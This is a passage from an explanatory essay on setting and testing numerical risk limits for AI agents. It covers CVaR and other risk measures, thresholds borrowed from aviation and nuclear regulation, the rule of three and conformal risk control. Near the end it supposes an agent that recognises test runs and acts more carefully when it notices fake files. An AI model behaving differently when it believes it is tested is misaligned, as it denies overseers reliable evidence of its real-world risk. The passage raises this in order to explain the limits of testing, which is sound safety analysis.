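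CVaR is often defined as the average of the losses above the VaR. This shortcut gives the right answer if the loss varies continuously, but for plan B it would give $10 million, the average over the worst 0.9% of cases rather than the worst 1%. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, warns that the shortcut is not coherent in general. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out the version for discrete losses. Agents need this version because their losses are often zero in nearly every run.

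An equivalent formula, from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, makes CVaR much easier to work with:

> CVaR_α(L) = the minimum over all c of { c + (1/α) · E[max(0, L − c)] }.

One can think of c as a reserve that the company sets aside, and of 1/α as the price it pays for each dollar of loss that the reserve does not cover. The formula follows in four steps:

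1. Take any reserve c. Every loss satisfies L ≤ c + max(0, L − c), because a loss is either at most c or equal to c plus the excess.
2. Average both sides over the worst fraction α of cases. The left side becomes CVaR, so CVaR is at most c plus the average excess in those cases.
3. That average is the excess in the worst cases, weighted by probability and divided by α. The excess is never negative, so counting it over all cases instead can only increase it. Hence CVaR ≤ c + (1/α) · E[max(0, L − c)] for every c.
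4. Now set c equal to the VaR. In the worst cases the loss is at least c, so step 1 holds with equality. In all other cases the loss is at most c, so there is no excess and step 3 adds nothing. The two sides are equal, which means that the minimum is the CVaR.

For plan A at α = 1%, a reserve of zero gives 100 × $2,000 = $200,000. A reserve of $50,000 gives $150,000, and a reserve of $100,000 gives the minimum, $100,000. Beyond that, each extra dollar of reserve adds a dollar to the total. Another dollar of reserve costs one dollar and saves P(L > c)/α dollars, so it is worth adding as long as the chance that the loss exceeds the reserve is above α. The best reserve is therefore the VaR, so the calculation gives the VaR as well.

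### What a CVaR limit guarantees

CVaR is never below VaR, because it averages losses that are all at least as large as the VaR. A limit CVaR_α(L) ≤ b therefore implies VaR_α(L) ≤ b, which is the chance constraint P(L > b) ≤ α. In the example, a 1% CVaR of at most $500,000 guarantees that the probability of a loss above $500,000 is at most 1%.

It guarantees more than that if losses cannot be negative. A loss of at least K with a probability p below α contributes at least pK/α to the CVaR, so for every K above b,

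> P(L ≥ K) ≤ α·b / K.

Under the same limit, the probability of losing $10 million or more can be at most 0.05%, and the probability of losing $400 million or more can be at most 1 in 80,000. Plan B breaks the first bound, and plan C narrowly meets the second. A plan can also satisfy a bound on the probability of a loss and still exceed the CVaR limit. Plan B satisfies P(L > $500,000) ≤ 1%, but its CVaR is $9 million.

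CVaR is also coherent. If the agent moves both subsidiaries' records separately under plan B, the CVaR at 1% is about $10.1 million, below the $18 million sum of the two moves' individual CVaRs. If it puts them in one database, the CVaR is $18 million. A CVaR limit therefore favours separate databases, whereas a VaR limit favours the shared one.

By a general theorem, a coherent risk measure is always the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, Föllmer and Weber give the set as all distributions that multiply no probability by more than 1/α. A CVaR limit at 1% therefore limits expected loss even if any failure is up to 100 times as likely as the agent believes. For plan C, multiplying 1 in 100,000 by 100 gives 1 in 1,000, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $400 million is an expected loss of $400,000, the figure in the table. The factor doesn't protect against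 failures that the agent's model leaves out, because the model in effect gives them a probability of zero, and multiplying that by 100 still gives zero.

### Why CVaR is easier to optimise

Suppose an agent estimates risk from 10,000 simulated runs and adjusts its plan to meet the limit. A chance constraint counts only how many runs are above the threshold. A small change to the plan usually leaves that number the same, until one run crosses the threshold and the number jumps. The agent therefore has little information about which changes would bring it closer to the limit. Rockafellar and Uryasev cite earlier work in which VaR, calculated from scenarios, had many local minima, points that no small change improves although a better solution exists elsewhere.

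CVaR changes gradually, because every dollar of excess counts. If the loss in each run is a convex function of the decision, so is the CVaR, and any local minimum is then the best solution overall. If the losses are also linear in the decision, the whole problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many runs. To write it, one gives each of the N runs a number u that is at least zero and at least that run's loss minus c, and then requires

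> c + (1/(αN)) · (sum of all the u's) ≤ b.

Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on a portfolio of large-company shares, government bonds and small-company shares. They assumed normally distributed returns so that they could check the method against a known answer. They had proved that, for such returns, minimising VaR, CVaR or variance gives the same portfolio if the required return is binding. This suggests that the form of the limit matters most when losses are far from normally distributed, as they are for an agent that almost always succeeds and very rarely causes a disaster.

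An agent loses part of this advantage when it faces all-or-nothing choices. A storage agent either deletes a folder or keeps it, so even with a CVaR limit it may have to search through many combinations of folders.

### The cost of averaging the tail

CVaR accounts for severity only by averaging losses. If a plan's total chance of any loss is below 1%, its CVaR at 1% is 100 times its expected loss. For plans B and C, the $500,000 limit is therefore a $5,000 limit on expected loss. A 1-in-100,000 chance of ruin counts the same as a 1-in-100 chance of losing $400,000, though the company would probably regard the second risk as far less serious.

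The company could lower α to 1 in 100,000, which raises the CVaR of plan C to $400 million. But then the measure depends entirely on the rarest outcomes, for which there is the least evidence. Outcomes outside the tail also have no effect on CVaR. A plan that loses $100,000 every time has the same CVaR as plan A, so a CVaR limit works best alongside an objective that includes ordinary losses.

Small errors in the probabilities can also have a large effect on CVaR. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) bounds the true CVaR when the model's probability of staying below any given loss is too high by at most ε. Part of the bound is ε/α times the largest possible loss. With α = 1%, an error of 0.1 percentage points and a largest possible loss of $400 million, the true CVaR could be $40 million even if the model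 predicts no losses.

VaR is often steadier than CVaR, but this comes from an unwelcome insensitivity to the tail. As Föllmer and Weber explain, that insensitivity makes VaR robust in the classical statistical sense, while CVaR is meant to be sensitive to the tail.

### Choosing the weights

CVaR gives equal weight to all the cases in the tail and no weight to the rest. A *spectral risk measure* lets someone choose the weights:

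> ρ_φ(L) = ∫₀¹ φ(p) · VaR_p(L) dp.

Here p runs from the worst cases, near 0, to the best, near 1, and φ(p) is the weight at each point. To calculate the measure from simulated runs, one sorts them by loss, multiplies each loss by its weight and adds the results. Acerbi proved that such a measure is coherent exactly when the weights are never negative, add up to 1 and never increase from worse cases to better ones. A constant weight gives the expected loss. VaR puts all its weight on one point and none on worse cases, so it is not coherent.

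Mixtures of CVaRs at different levels belong to this family. Suppose the company averages the CVaR at 1% and the CVaR at 1 in 100,000. The result is $100,000 for plan A, $9.5 million for plan B and $200.2 million for plan C, so a limit of $500,000 rules out B and C. This average gives each case in the worst 1 in 100,000 about 1,000 times the weight of each other case in the worst 1%.

This form can distinguish plans at every level of severity and still be coherent, but someone has to choose a whole curve of weights. Acerbi finds no natural choice on financial grounds and treats the curve as expressing an investor's own attitude to risk. An operator who can't explain why the worst cases should get 1,000 times the weight may prefer two separate CVaR limits, which are easier to discuss.

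### Entropic risk

Entropic risk averages the exponential of the loss and converts the result back into dollars:

> Ent_s(L) = s · ln E[exp(L/s)].

The scale s is an amount of money that someone has to choose. At a scale of $1 million, plan C's loss of $400 million adds exp(400) times its probability, 1 in 100,000, to the average. The logarithm of that product is about 388, which gives the $388 million in the table. Entropic risk approaches the expected loss when s is very large and the worst possible loss when s is very small.

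Which plans pass depends heavily on the scale. With a limit of $500,000, plans B and C fail at a scale of $1 million. At $10 million, the figure for B falls to about $153,000 and only C fails. At $100 million, the figures are about $95,000 for B and $54,000 for C, and all three plans pass.

The best argument for entropic risk is that it is exactly additive for independent losses. Splitting a job into 101 independent tasks doesn't change the total risk, so a company can keep one running account, and an agent gains nothing by dividing its work. Entropic risk is higher when one failure can cause several losses. With plan B at a scale of $1 million, it is about $10.6 million for moving the two subsidiaries separately and about $15.3 million for putting them in one database. Because the combined risk exceeds the sum of the parts, entropic risk isn't a coherent risk measure, but it is a convex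 one.

The main drawback of entropic risk is that the least certain probabilities can dominate the result. If plan C's failure had a probability of 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in 100,000, its entropic risk at the $1 million scale would still be $372 million. The plan would pass the $500,000 limit only if the probability were below about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which nobody can support with evidence. Almost any imaginable catastrophe could therefore block a plan unless the agent assigns it zero probability. If the probability of large losses falls only as a power of their size, as in some models of disasters, entropic risk is infinite at every scale.

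### Expected utility with growing aversion to loss

A limit on expected concave utility also gives larger losses more than proportional weight, but lets someone choose how fast the weight grows. One writes down a utility function u, under which each further dollar of loss matters more than the last, and requires its average to reach some level u₀:

> E[u(−L)] ≥ u₀.

It is often easier to work with the negative of the utility, called a penalty. The last row of the table uses the squared loss as the penalty, with losses in millions of dollars, so the first million adds 1 and the second adds 3. The limit is an expected penalty of 1, which bars any plan that is worse, by this measure, than a sure loss of $1 million. Plan C has an expected penalty of 0.00001 × 400² = 1.6 and fails, while plan B has one of 0.009 × 10² = 0.9 and just passes.

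Föllmer and Weber convert such a limit into dollars by finding the reserve that would make a plan acceptable. Plan C needs about $84 million, which leaves a loss of about $316 million and brings the average penalty down to 1. This reserve is a convex risk measure, and with an exponential penalty it becomes entropic risk, up to a constant. The squared penalty reacts much more moderately to rare events. If plan C's failure were ten times less likely, its score would fall tenfold, to 0.16.

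Expected utility has the strongest foundation in decision theory, because von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if maximising it. A single utility function can also cover everything from small nuisances to bankruptcy without an arbitrary cut-off.

But the penalty function is hard to choose, and small differences in its shape can matter. Rockafellar warns that it is difficult to predict how a penalty function will affect the losses under the chosen plan. He also notes that minimising a penalty may favour a plan that is very likely to lose a modest amount. For example, a plan that loses $10,000 every time has an average squared loss of 0.0001, half that of plan A, although it loses five times as much on average.

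### Matching the form to what is known

All these forms except chance constraints and VaR need a loss scale on which differences are meaningful. Suppose the company records only whether a violation happened, with a loss of 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then P(V), and the CVaR is P(V)/α, up to a maximum of 1. The spectral, entropic and utility limits also depend only on P(V), so without information about severity, the more complicated forms offer no improvement over a chance constraint.

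When a limit is set on a scale of loss, whether a plan passes depends on the prices assigned to the harms. If the company had priced the leak of bank details at $40 million instead of $400 million, plan C would score 0.016 on squared loss and pass easily. Its entropic risk at the $1 million scale would be about $28 million, so it would still fail that limit. A chance constraint on the leak itself would give the same result at either price.

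Combining limits can make up for the weaknesses of each, but not every combination is useful. For example, the chance constraint, CVaR limit and squared-loss limit in the table together rule out all three plans. The company would probably prefer a CVaR limit of $500,000 at 1% and a separate limit of 1 in a million on the probability of losing more than $100 million. These rule out plans B and C respectively, leaving plan A, which has the lowest average loss and the smallest worst-case loss.

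| Form | What it needs | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | A scale of loss and average losses | Many small losses that the company can absorb | A rare disaster counts the same as a small certain loss |
| Chance constraint | A yes-or-no violation and its probability | Harms that nobody can price, or that are about equally bad whenever they occur | Ignores severity |
| VaR | A ranking of losses and a cut-off | The same cases as a chance constraint, when the violation is a loss above a threshold | Ignores losses beyond the cut-off and can penalise spreading risk |
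| CVaR | A scale of loss and good estimates of the tail | Losses in money that vary widely in size, especially when an algorithm must optimise the plan | Averages within the tail, so a tiny chance of ruin can pass |
| Spectral risk measure | The same as CVaR, plus a curve of weights | Operators who can justify giving some bad cases more weight than others | The choice of weights is subjective |
| Entropic risk | A scale of loss, a sensitivity s and reliable probabilities for extreme losses | Independent tasks under one running account, with a known maximum loss | The least certain probabilities can decide the result |
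| Expected concave utility | A utility for every size of loss | Decisions that trade off small and large losses within one valuation | The function is hard to choose and its effects are hard to predict |

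## Choosing the number and being able to test it

For moving its customer records, the company set a CVaR limit of $500,000 and a 1-in-a-million cap on the chance of losing more than $100 million. These are round numbers that a manager could have picked arbitrarily. The manager could justify a limit by borrowing one from another industry, comparing the agent with a person doing the same job, or weighing the possible harm against the benefit. It must also be possible to test whether the agent meets the limit. A few thousand tests can be enough for a limit of 1 in 1,000, but a limit of 1 in a billion would take billions of tests.

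### Borrowing a number from another industry

Perhaps the best-known safety figure in engineering is one in a billion. The FAA uses it for catastrophic failure conditions, which kill two or more people and usually destroy the aeroplane. Each should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for failures that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people.

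The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that it had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹.

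The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed with it, and with fail-safe design rules, have turned out acceptably safe in service. Nobody derived it from how much risk passengers will accept. A design that meets the figure on paper can still be inadequate if experience shows that the failure happens. The design also generally must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

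A company that copied 10⁻⁹ for its agent would have to apply it per hour, as aviation does. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour, each with a risk of 10⁻⁹, has a risk of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the aviation figure. The company would also have to list the separate ways the agent can fail, because the aviation figure applies separately to each of about 100 ways an aircraft can fail.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its limit as a fraction of existing risk instead of an absolute figure. Under its safety goals, the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the plant should add no more than 1 in 2 million a year. A second objective sets the same fraction for deaths from cancer. Many people in the industry had argued for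 1%.

An earlier proposal compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an advisory committee in 1980 used an estimate that pollution from coal kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours. For a nuclear plant producing the same amount of electricity, the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than 2.

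These precedents disagree. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed the thresholds of several industries and found that many regulators allow a risk of death of 1 in a million a year for any one person. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, however, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country, so a company could justify very different thresholds by choosing which precedent to cite.

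### Comparing the agent with a person

The company could also require the agent to be as safe as the employee who would otherwise do the job. Suppose an administrator destroys a live folder in 2% of clean-ups. A 2% limit for the agent would allow about four accidents a year, compared with the administrator's one every five years, because the four copies of the agent do 208 clean-ups a year and the administrator does ten. To keep the yearly total the same, the agent's limit would have to be about 0.1% per clean-up.

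The accidents may also differ in size. The coding agent in Infobae's report deleted tens of thousands of files in less than two minutes. An administrator deleting files by hand would probably notice a mistake long before losing that many.

Developers also compare a model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. But even if the new model misbehaves half as often per task, the number of incidents rises by 50% when people give it three times as many tasks.

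### Weighing harm against benefit

In the storage example, deleting a folder saves $20. A folder that nobody has opened for three years has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being live, so deleting it is worthwhile if losing a live folder costs less than $2 million. A six-month folder has a 1-in-100 chance, so the break-even cost is $2,000. The 1% ceiling lets the agent delete the three-year folders but not the six-month ones, which suits a company that estimates the cost of a loss at between $2,000 and $2 million. A 0.1% ceiling also protects 400 of the three-year folders, which makes sense only if a loss costs about $2 million or more.

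Every limit implies a price in this way, and calculating that price is a useful check on the limit. Rebuilding a live folder costs $1,000, so even the 1% ceiling is too strict unless the company also counts other losses, such as the trust of the people who lose their files.

Regulators have put a monetary value on preventing deaths for the same purpose. The 1980 committee suggested that nuclear plants spend up to $1 million to prevent one delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to prevent one early death. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure benefit, took the ratio of benefit to deaths in aviation, and applied it to shipping. Koessler and colleagues, who describe this method, doubt that it would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific advances.

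Some regulators lower the allowed probability of an accident faster than the harm grows. The Dutch nuclear rule limits the yearly probability to 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. An accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer, which is the same trade-off as in a limit on average squared loss.

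### Thresholds for AI developers

Developers of the most capable models face a similar choice when they decide whether to release one. Koessler and colleagues distinguish a *risk threshold*, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a *capability threshold*, which is an ability that a model must not have without extra safeguards. A risk threshold might be that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. A capability threshold might be the ability to give working instructions for obtaining a biological weapon.

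At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, but they left open whether to define these by capabilities or by estimates of risk. By June of that year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds, but no company appeared to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's AI Act does not set a number either. It requires the remaining risk of systems it classes as high-risk to be "judged to be acceptable".

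Risk thresholds are useful because they concern the harm itself and let a developer compare cyberattacks with biological weapons on one scale. A developer that fixes them in advance also can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, because there are few past incidents to learn from. A threshold also gives the developer a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those capability thresholds.

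That advice suits rare decisions with very high stakes better than it does an agent's routine work. A company can run a storage clean-up thousands of times on copies of its data and count the accidents, so it can base the decision directly on a numerical limit.

Koessler and colleagues also point out that a threshold on the *increase* in risk requires someone to define the starting level. If each developer measures its model against what competitors' models already make possible, or soon will, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk grows.

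### Whose tolerance counts

The manager who asks for the clean-up gets the savings, but if it goes wrong, the owners of the folders lose their work and customers may lose their data. According to *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the people who have to bear a risk should make the final judgement on it, with the best technical advice available. The guide adds that people accept much less risk when others impose it on them than when they choose it. Someone who goes solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend accepts a 1-in-100 chance of dying each year, but may object to a chemical plant that adds 1 in 100,000.

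Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, an overview of three papers, distinguishes two models of how an agent relates to its user. In the proxy model, the agent represents the user and should take the risks the user would take. In the off-the-shelf tool model, the agent is a product whose maker largely fixes its attitude to risk, and users choose a product that suits them. The proxy model works equally well for cautious and bold users when only their own money is at stake. But if the agent can delete other people's files, following a bold user's attitude to risk exposes those people to risks they never agreed to.

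A reckless agent can expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability, and the developer faces this risk across all its users. If an agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of destroying a user's data, each user can reasonably disregard that risk, but a developer with a million users should expect ten such accidents every year.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate source of limits on harm to the public, since companies don't bear its full consequences. For ordinary agents, it seems reasonable to let users tighten the limit as much as they like but loosen it only for losses they would bear themselves. Rethink Priorities also examines how an agent could learn a user's attitude to risk, such as by imitating the user's past choices or modelling stated preferences. It argues that some ways of collecting this information are much more reliable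 than others. Past choices seem a weak guide to very small risks, because few people have knowingly chosen between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a million.

### Small enough to accept, or small enough to ignore

An instruction to keep risk "negligible" could mean small enough to accept, so that the agent goes ahead but still counts the risk, or small enough to ignore, so that the agent plans as though the risk were zero.

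According to the HSE guide, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, keep it under review and reduce it when they can. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is, and they treat it as negligible when it hardly influences what they do. The guide's example of a negligible risk is the 1-in-10-million chance of being killed by lightning in a given year. But at that rate, lightning kills about six people a year in a country of 60 million, so a government may have reason to count a risk that each citizen ignores.

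There is a good argument for ignoring some extremely unlikely risks. If an agent gives full weight to every possibility, an astronomically large disaster to which it assigns a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ can outweigh everything else the company cares about. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for a willingness to let such possibilities determine one's choices. The two standard ways to avoid it are to set tiny probabilities to zero or to cap how much any outcome can count.

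The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to setting small probabilities to zero. Any cut-off looks arbitrary, and the verdict depends on how the outcomes are grouped, as with Barrington's two missile tests. Suppose a disk has 5,000 sectors, each with a 1-in-10-million chance of failing. An agent that ignores every risk below 1 in a million would ignore the risk to each sector, but it would take precautions against the single outcome "the disk fails", which has a probability of about 1 in 2,000.

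A cut-off also makes the agent indifferent between a small risk and a far smaller one when both are below it. Suppose one way of moving the payroll has a 1-in-2-million chance of destroying it, and a second way destroys it in only a thousandth of those same cases, a chance of 1 in 2 billion. The second way is safer, but if both chances are below the cut-off, the agent treats them as equal and would choose the first way to save one cent.

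A more careful version, called tail discounting, ranks all outcomes and ignores the most extreme ones up to a fixed total probability. Value at risk ignores the worst cases in much the same way. Tail discounting removes the grouping problem, but an agent that follows it is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off.

Most of these problems disappear if the agent accepts small risks and counts each one against its yearly allowance, instead of ignoring them. The company can set aside part of that allowance, say a tenth, for all the risks too unlikely to list. The tenth is a guess, but the small risks then count as a group, and the agent still has a reason to prefer a risk of 1 in 2 billion to one of 1 in 2 million.

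### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the company tests the storage agent on n independent clean-ups and sees no violation. If the true risk per clean-up is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes the record very unlikely, so one can ask for the largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

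> p ≈ 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, if no violation occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. If one violation occurs, the bound is about 4.7/n.

| Limit to be shown | Trials needed with no violation | Trials needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

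At ten cents per trial, 3,000 trials cost $300 and 3 billion cost $300 million. The simulation in which OpenAI compared its two models had more than 54,000 tasks. Even with no violations, a test of that size could support a limit no stricter than about 1 in 18,000 per task.

The amount of testing needed also depends on the limit's unit. Checking a limit of 1% per year for all copies of the storage agent requires 300 years without a failure, or about 62,000 clean-ups at 208 a year if each carries the same independent risk. The trials have to be independent draws from the work that the agent will do. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each gives 3,000 trials but little evidence about how the agent would behave in a 31st scenario.

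The 95% means that an agent whose risk is at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20, not that an agent that passes has a 95% probability of being below the limit. If a company tests 20 different versions of an agent, each with a risk of exactly 0.1%, there is therefore a 64% chance that at least one passes the test for 0.1%. Agents with a risk below the limit can also fail. An agent with a true risk of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of at least one violation in 3,000 trials. To have a 90% chance of no violations, an agent needs a risk of about 0.0035%, nearly 30 times lower than the limit.

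### Setting a threshold on held-out data

The rule of three checks an agent that is already finished. *Conformal risk control* uses test data to decide how cautious the agent has to be. Suppose the agent gives every folder a score for how sure it is that the folder is dead, and deletes only folders that score above some threshold. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of live folders it deletes. The company takes 999 folders whose status it knows and that nobody used to build the agent. It wants the average loss to be at most 1%, counting 1 for each live folder deleted and 0 otherwise. With m for the number of live folders the agent would delete, the company picks the lowest threshold at which

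> (m + 1)/(999 + 1) ≤ 0.01,

so at most nine of the 999 may be mistakes.

The extra 1 stands for the next folder, which the company counts as a mistake because it can't yet see the result. Someone who could see all 1,000 folders could choose the lowest threshold with at most ten mistakes among them. The company's threshold is at least as high as that one, because the company counts the unseen folder as a mistake. If that folder is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the chance that it is one of the mistakes is at most 1%. This argument holds even if the agent's scores are inaccurate, but it requires *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the test folders and the new one was equally likely.

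Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, applied the idea to a chain of three language models. A small, cheap model answers first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the question goes to a larger model and, if needed, to a third. Each question gets its accepted answer from at most one model, so the three models' shares of wrong answers add up exactly to the total. A limit on the total can therefore be split into a budget for each model. Sun and colleagues chose candidate thresholds on one set of questions, picked among them on a second, and checked each model's share of wrong answers on further sets of 318, 318 and 384 questions.

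With a total limit of 45% wrong answers, the chain passed on all three benchmarks, with error rates of 17% to 35% on new questions. The strictest limits it passed were 30% for school mathematics, 35% for general knowledge and 40% for completing everyday descriptions. These limits are far too high for deleting data. Even with no errors, a set of 318 questions can't support a limit below 1/319, or about 0.3%. The middle model alone was also cheaper and more accurate than the chain on every benchmark. The useful result is the accounting, which shows which model used up its error budget when the whole chain fails the check.

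The guarantee leaves out some errors, because the chain returns its best guess when no model is confident enough, and Sun and colleagues count such answers as causing no loss. The guarantee is also an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including those in which the system fails its check and is never used. Under this method, 999 trials without a violation are enough for a limit of 0.1%, which is a third of the number needed under the rule of three. But an agent with a true risk of 0.2% passes that check 13.5% of the time, and the company then runs an agent at twice the limit. The average risk is still only 0.027%, because the company doesn't use the agent in the other 86.5% of repetitions. Someone who intends to deploy a single agent once usually wants the stronger guarantee of the rule of three.

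### When the tests differ from the job

Both methods assume that the agent will meet the same kinds of cases in use as in testing. Suppose the agent destroys live data half the time when a folder contains links to other folders. If none of the 3,000 test clean-ups had such links, the tests show no failures and the bound is 0.1%. If 1 in 100 real clean-ups has them, the true risk is 0.5%. An update to the model can also push the true risk above the bound, because the tests were run on the old version. Sun and colleagues leave changing conditions, and questions that depend on earlier ones, to future work.

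An agent that can recognise a test causes a more serious problem, because even a perfect copy of the real mix of tasks may not show how it behaves in real use. Suppose the agent behaves more carefully whenever it notices that the files are fake, and it notices this in 90% of trials. Only the other 300 of the 3,000 trials show how it behaves on real files, so the bound for real use is about 1% instead of 0.1%. If it notices every time, the trials give no bound on the risk in real use. The company usually can't tell which trials the agent recognised. Using copies of real jobs, with real file names and ordinary mistakes in them, makes recognition harder, but a clean record doesn't show whether this worked.

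### Estimating rarer failures

When a limit is too strict to test directly, one approach is to test parts separately. Aviation does this for its one-in-a-billion figure. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour, each part can have a failure probability as high as about 1 in 32,000 per hour, which roughly 95,000 hours of testing without a failure can support. The storage agent could likewise be paired with a separate program that blocks dangerous deletions. The FAA warns that the parts may not be independent in practice and calls for specific studies to check.

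A second approach, *importance sampling*, tests dangerous situations more often than they occur, then adjusts the results for how often they do occur. Suppose linked folders turn up in 1 of 10,000 clean-ups. In ordinary testing, 3,000 trials would probably include none. The company can instead build 1,000 clean-ups that all contain linked folders. If the agent destroys live data in 200 of them, its risk from this cause is 20% of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 50,000. If it destroys no live data, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.3% of 1 in 10,000, or 3 in 10 million. Both figures depend on knowing how often linked folders occur, and neither covers dangers nobody thought to test.

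Language models offer a third possibility, because they compute a probability for each piece of text they might produce next. A tester who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to write a specific destructive command in a given situation, even if it would do so only once in 100 million attempts. Each test then yields a probability instead of a yes or no, and the tester can track how the highest probability grows as they test more situations. Suppose the highest is typically 1 in 100 million among 100 situations and 1 in a million among 10,000. If the trend continues, the highest among a million situations will be about 1 in 10,000. This is a forecast, not a bound, because the trend may change beyond the situations tested. It also covers only the commands the tester wrote down, while an agent can destroy the same folder with many different commands or through several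 steps that each look harmless.

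## Telling a language model to be careful, or training it to be

Once a company has chosen a limit, it has to convey it to the agent. Most agents run on language models, so the easiest way is to write the limit into the instructions, either in words ("avoid anything likely to destroy live data") or as a number ("keep the chance below 1%"). A developer can also train the model to act cautiously without any instruction. Researchers have tried all three, and so far these methods change how cautious a model is overall much more reliably than they hold it to a stated level of risk.

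### Words for probabilities

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the probabilities that 19 language models gave for 11 expressions of likelihood with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and agreed almost exactly with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and about 37% for people. People also disagree among themselves about "possible", which some take to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near one half.

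Most models also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable", so an agent that reports data loss as "unlikely" may mean a somewhat higher chance than the manager reading the report assumes. Asking for a short explanation with each number made each model's answers steadier but increased the differences between models. A company that switches models could therefore change its risk limit without editing the instructions.

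The list of expressions did not include "safely" or "negligible", and the test could hardly have measured how models interpret them. The models had to answer with a whole number from 0 to 100, so the smallest nonzero risk they could give was 1%. Whether a model took "negligible" to mean 1 in 200 or 1 in 10 million, it would have had to answer 0 or 1.

### Numbers in the instructions

A number is less ambiguous than a word, but the model still has to apply it. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models multiple-choice questions, told them how many points they would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and asked them to score as high as possible. In the most extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the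 time. They also refused some questions when a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing.

The models could do the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues removed the questions and offered the same payoffs as a plain gamble, the refusal rate rose to between 93% and 99%. They attribute the difference to the full task combining three skills, which are answering the question, judging how likely the answer is to be right, and weighing that chance against the payoffs. Asking for each skill in a separate prompt improved scores considerably. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses eight, a model should answer only when its answer is at least 89% likely to be right. With those payoffs, on a scale where 1 means every answer is right and 0 means every question is refused, the six models averaged −3.66 on the science questions when the prompt omitted the payoffs, −3.47 when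 it stated them, and −1.31 with separate prompts.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones calculate more exactly. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens and a sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the coin flip at almost exactly its average payoff. But the 2024 models could already handle plain gambles, so this result doesn't show that newer models apply a stated number correctly in the middle of a task.

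A storage agent under a 1% limit must do more than Wu and colleagues' models did. It must estimate how likely each folder is to be live, add up the risk of everything it has deleted so far, and stop before the total passes the limit. Their results suggest splitting up these tasks. The agent could write down an estimate for each folder before it considers deleting anything, and an ordinary program could do the addition.

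### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

An agent can also fail to act on what it knows about risk. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from each of 328 simulated runs in which an agent did something risky. In the knowledge test, a model read a short summary of the run and had to say whether the agent's action was risky. For example, a user with a nearly full disk asked for more space, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. In the identification test, the model made the same judgment from the full record of the run. In the execution test, it took over the run just before the risky action and decided what to do next.

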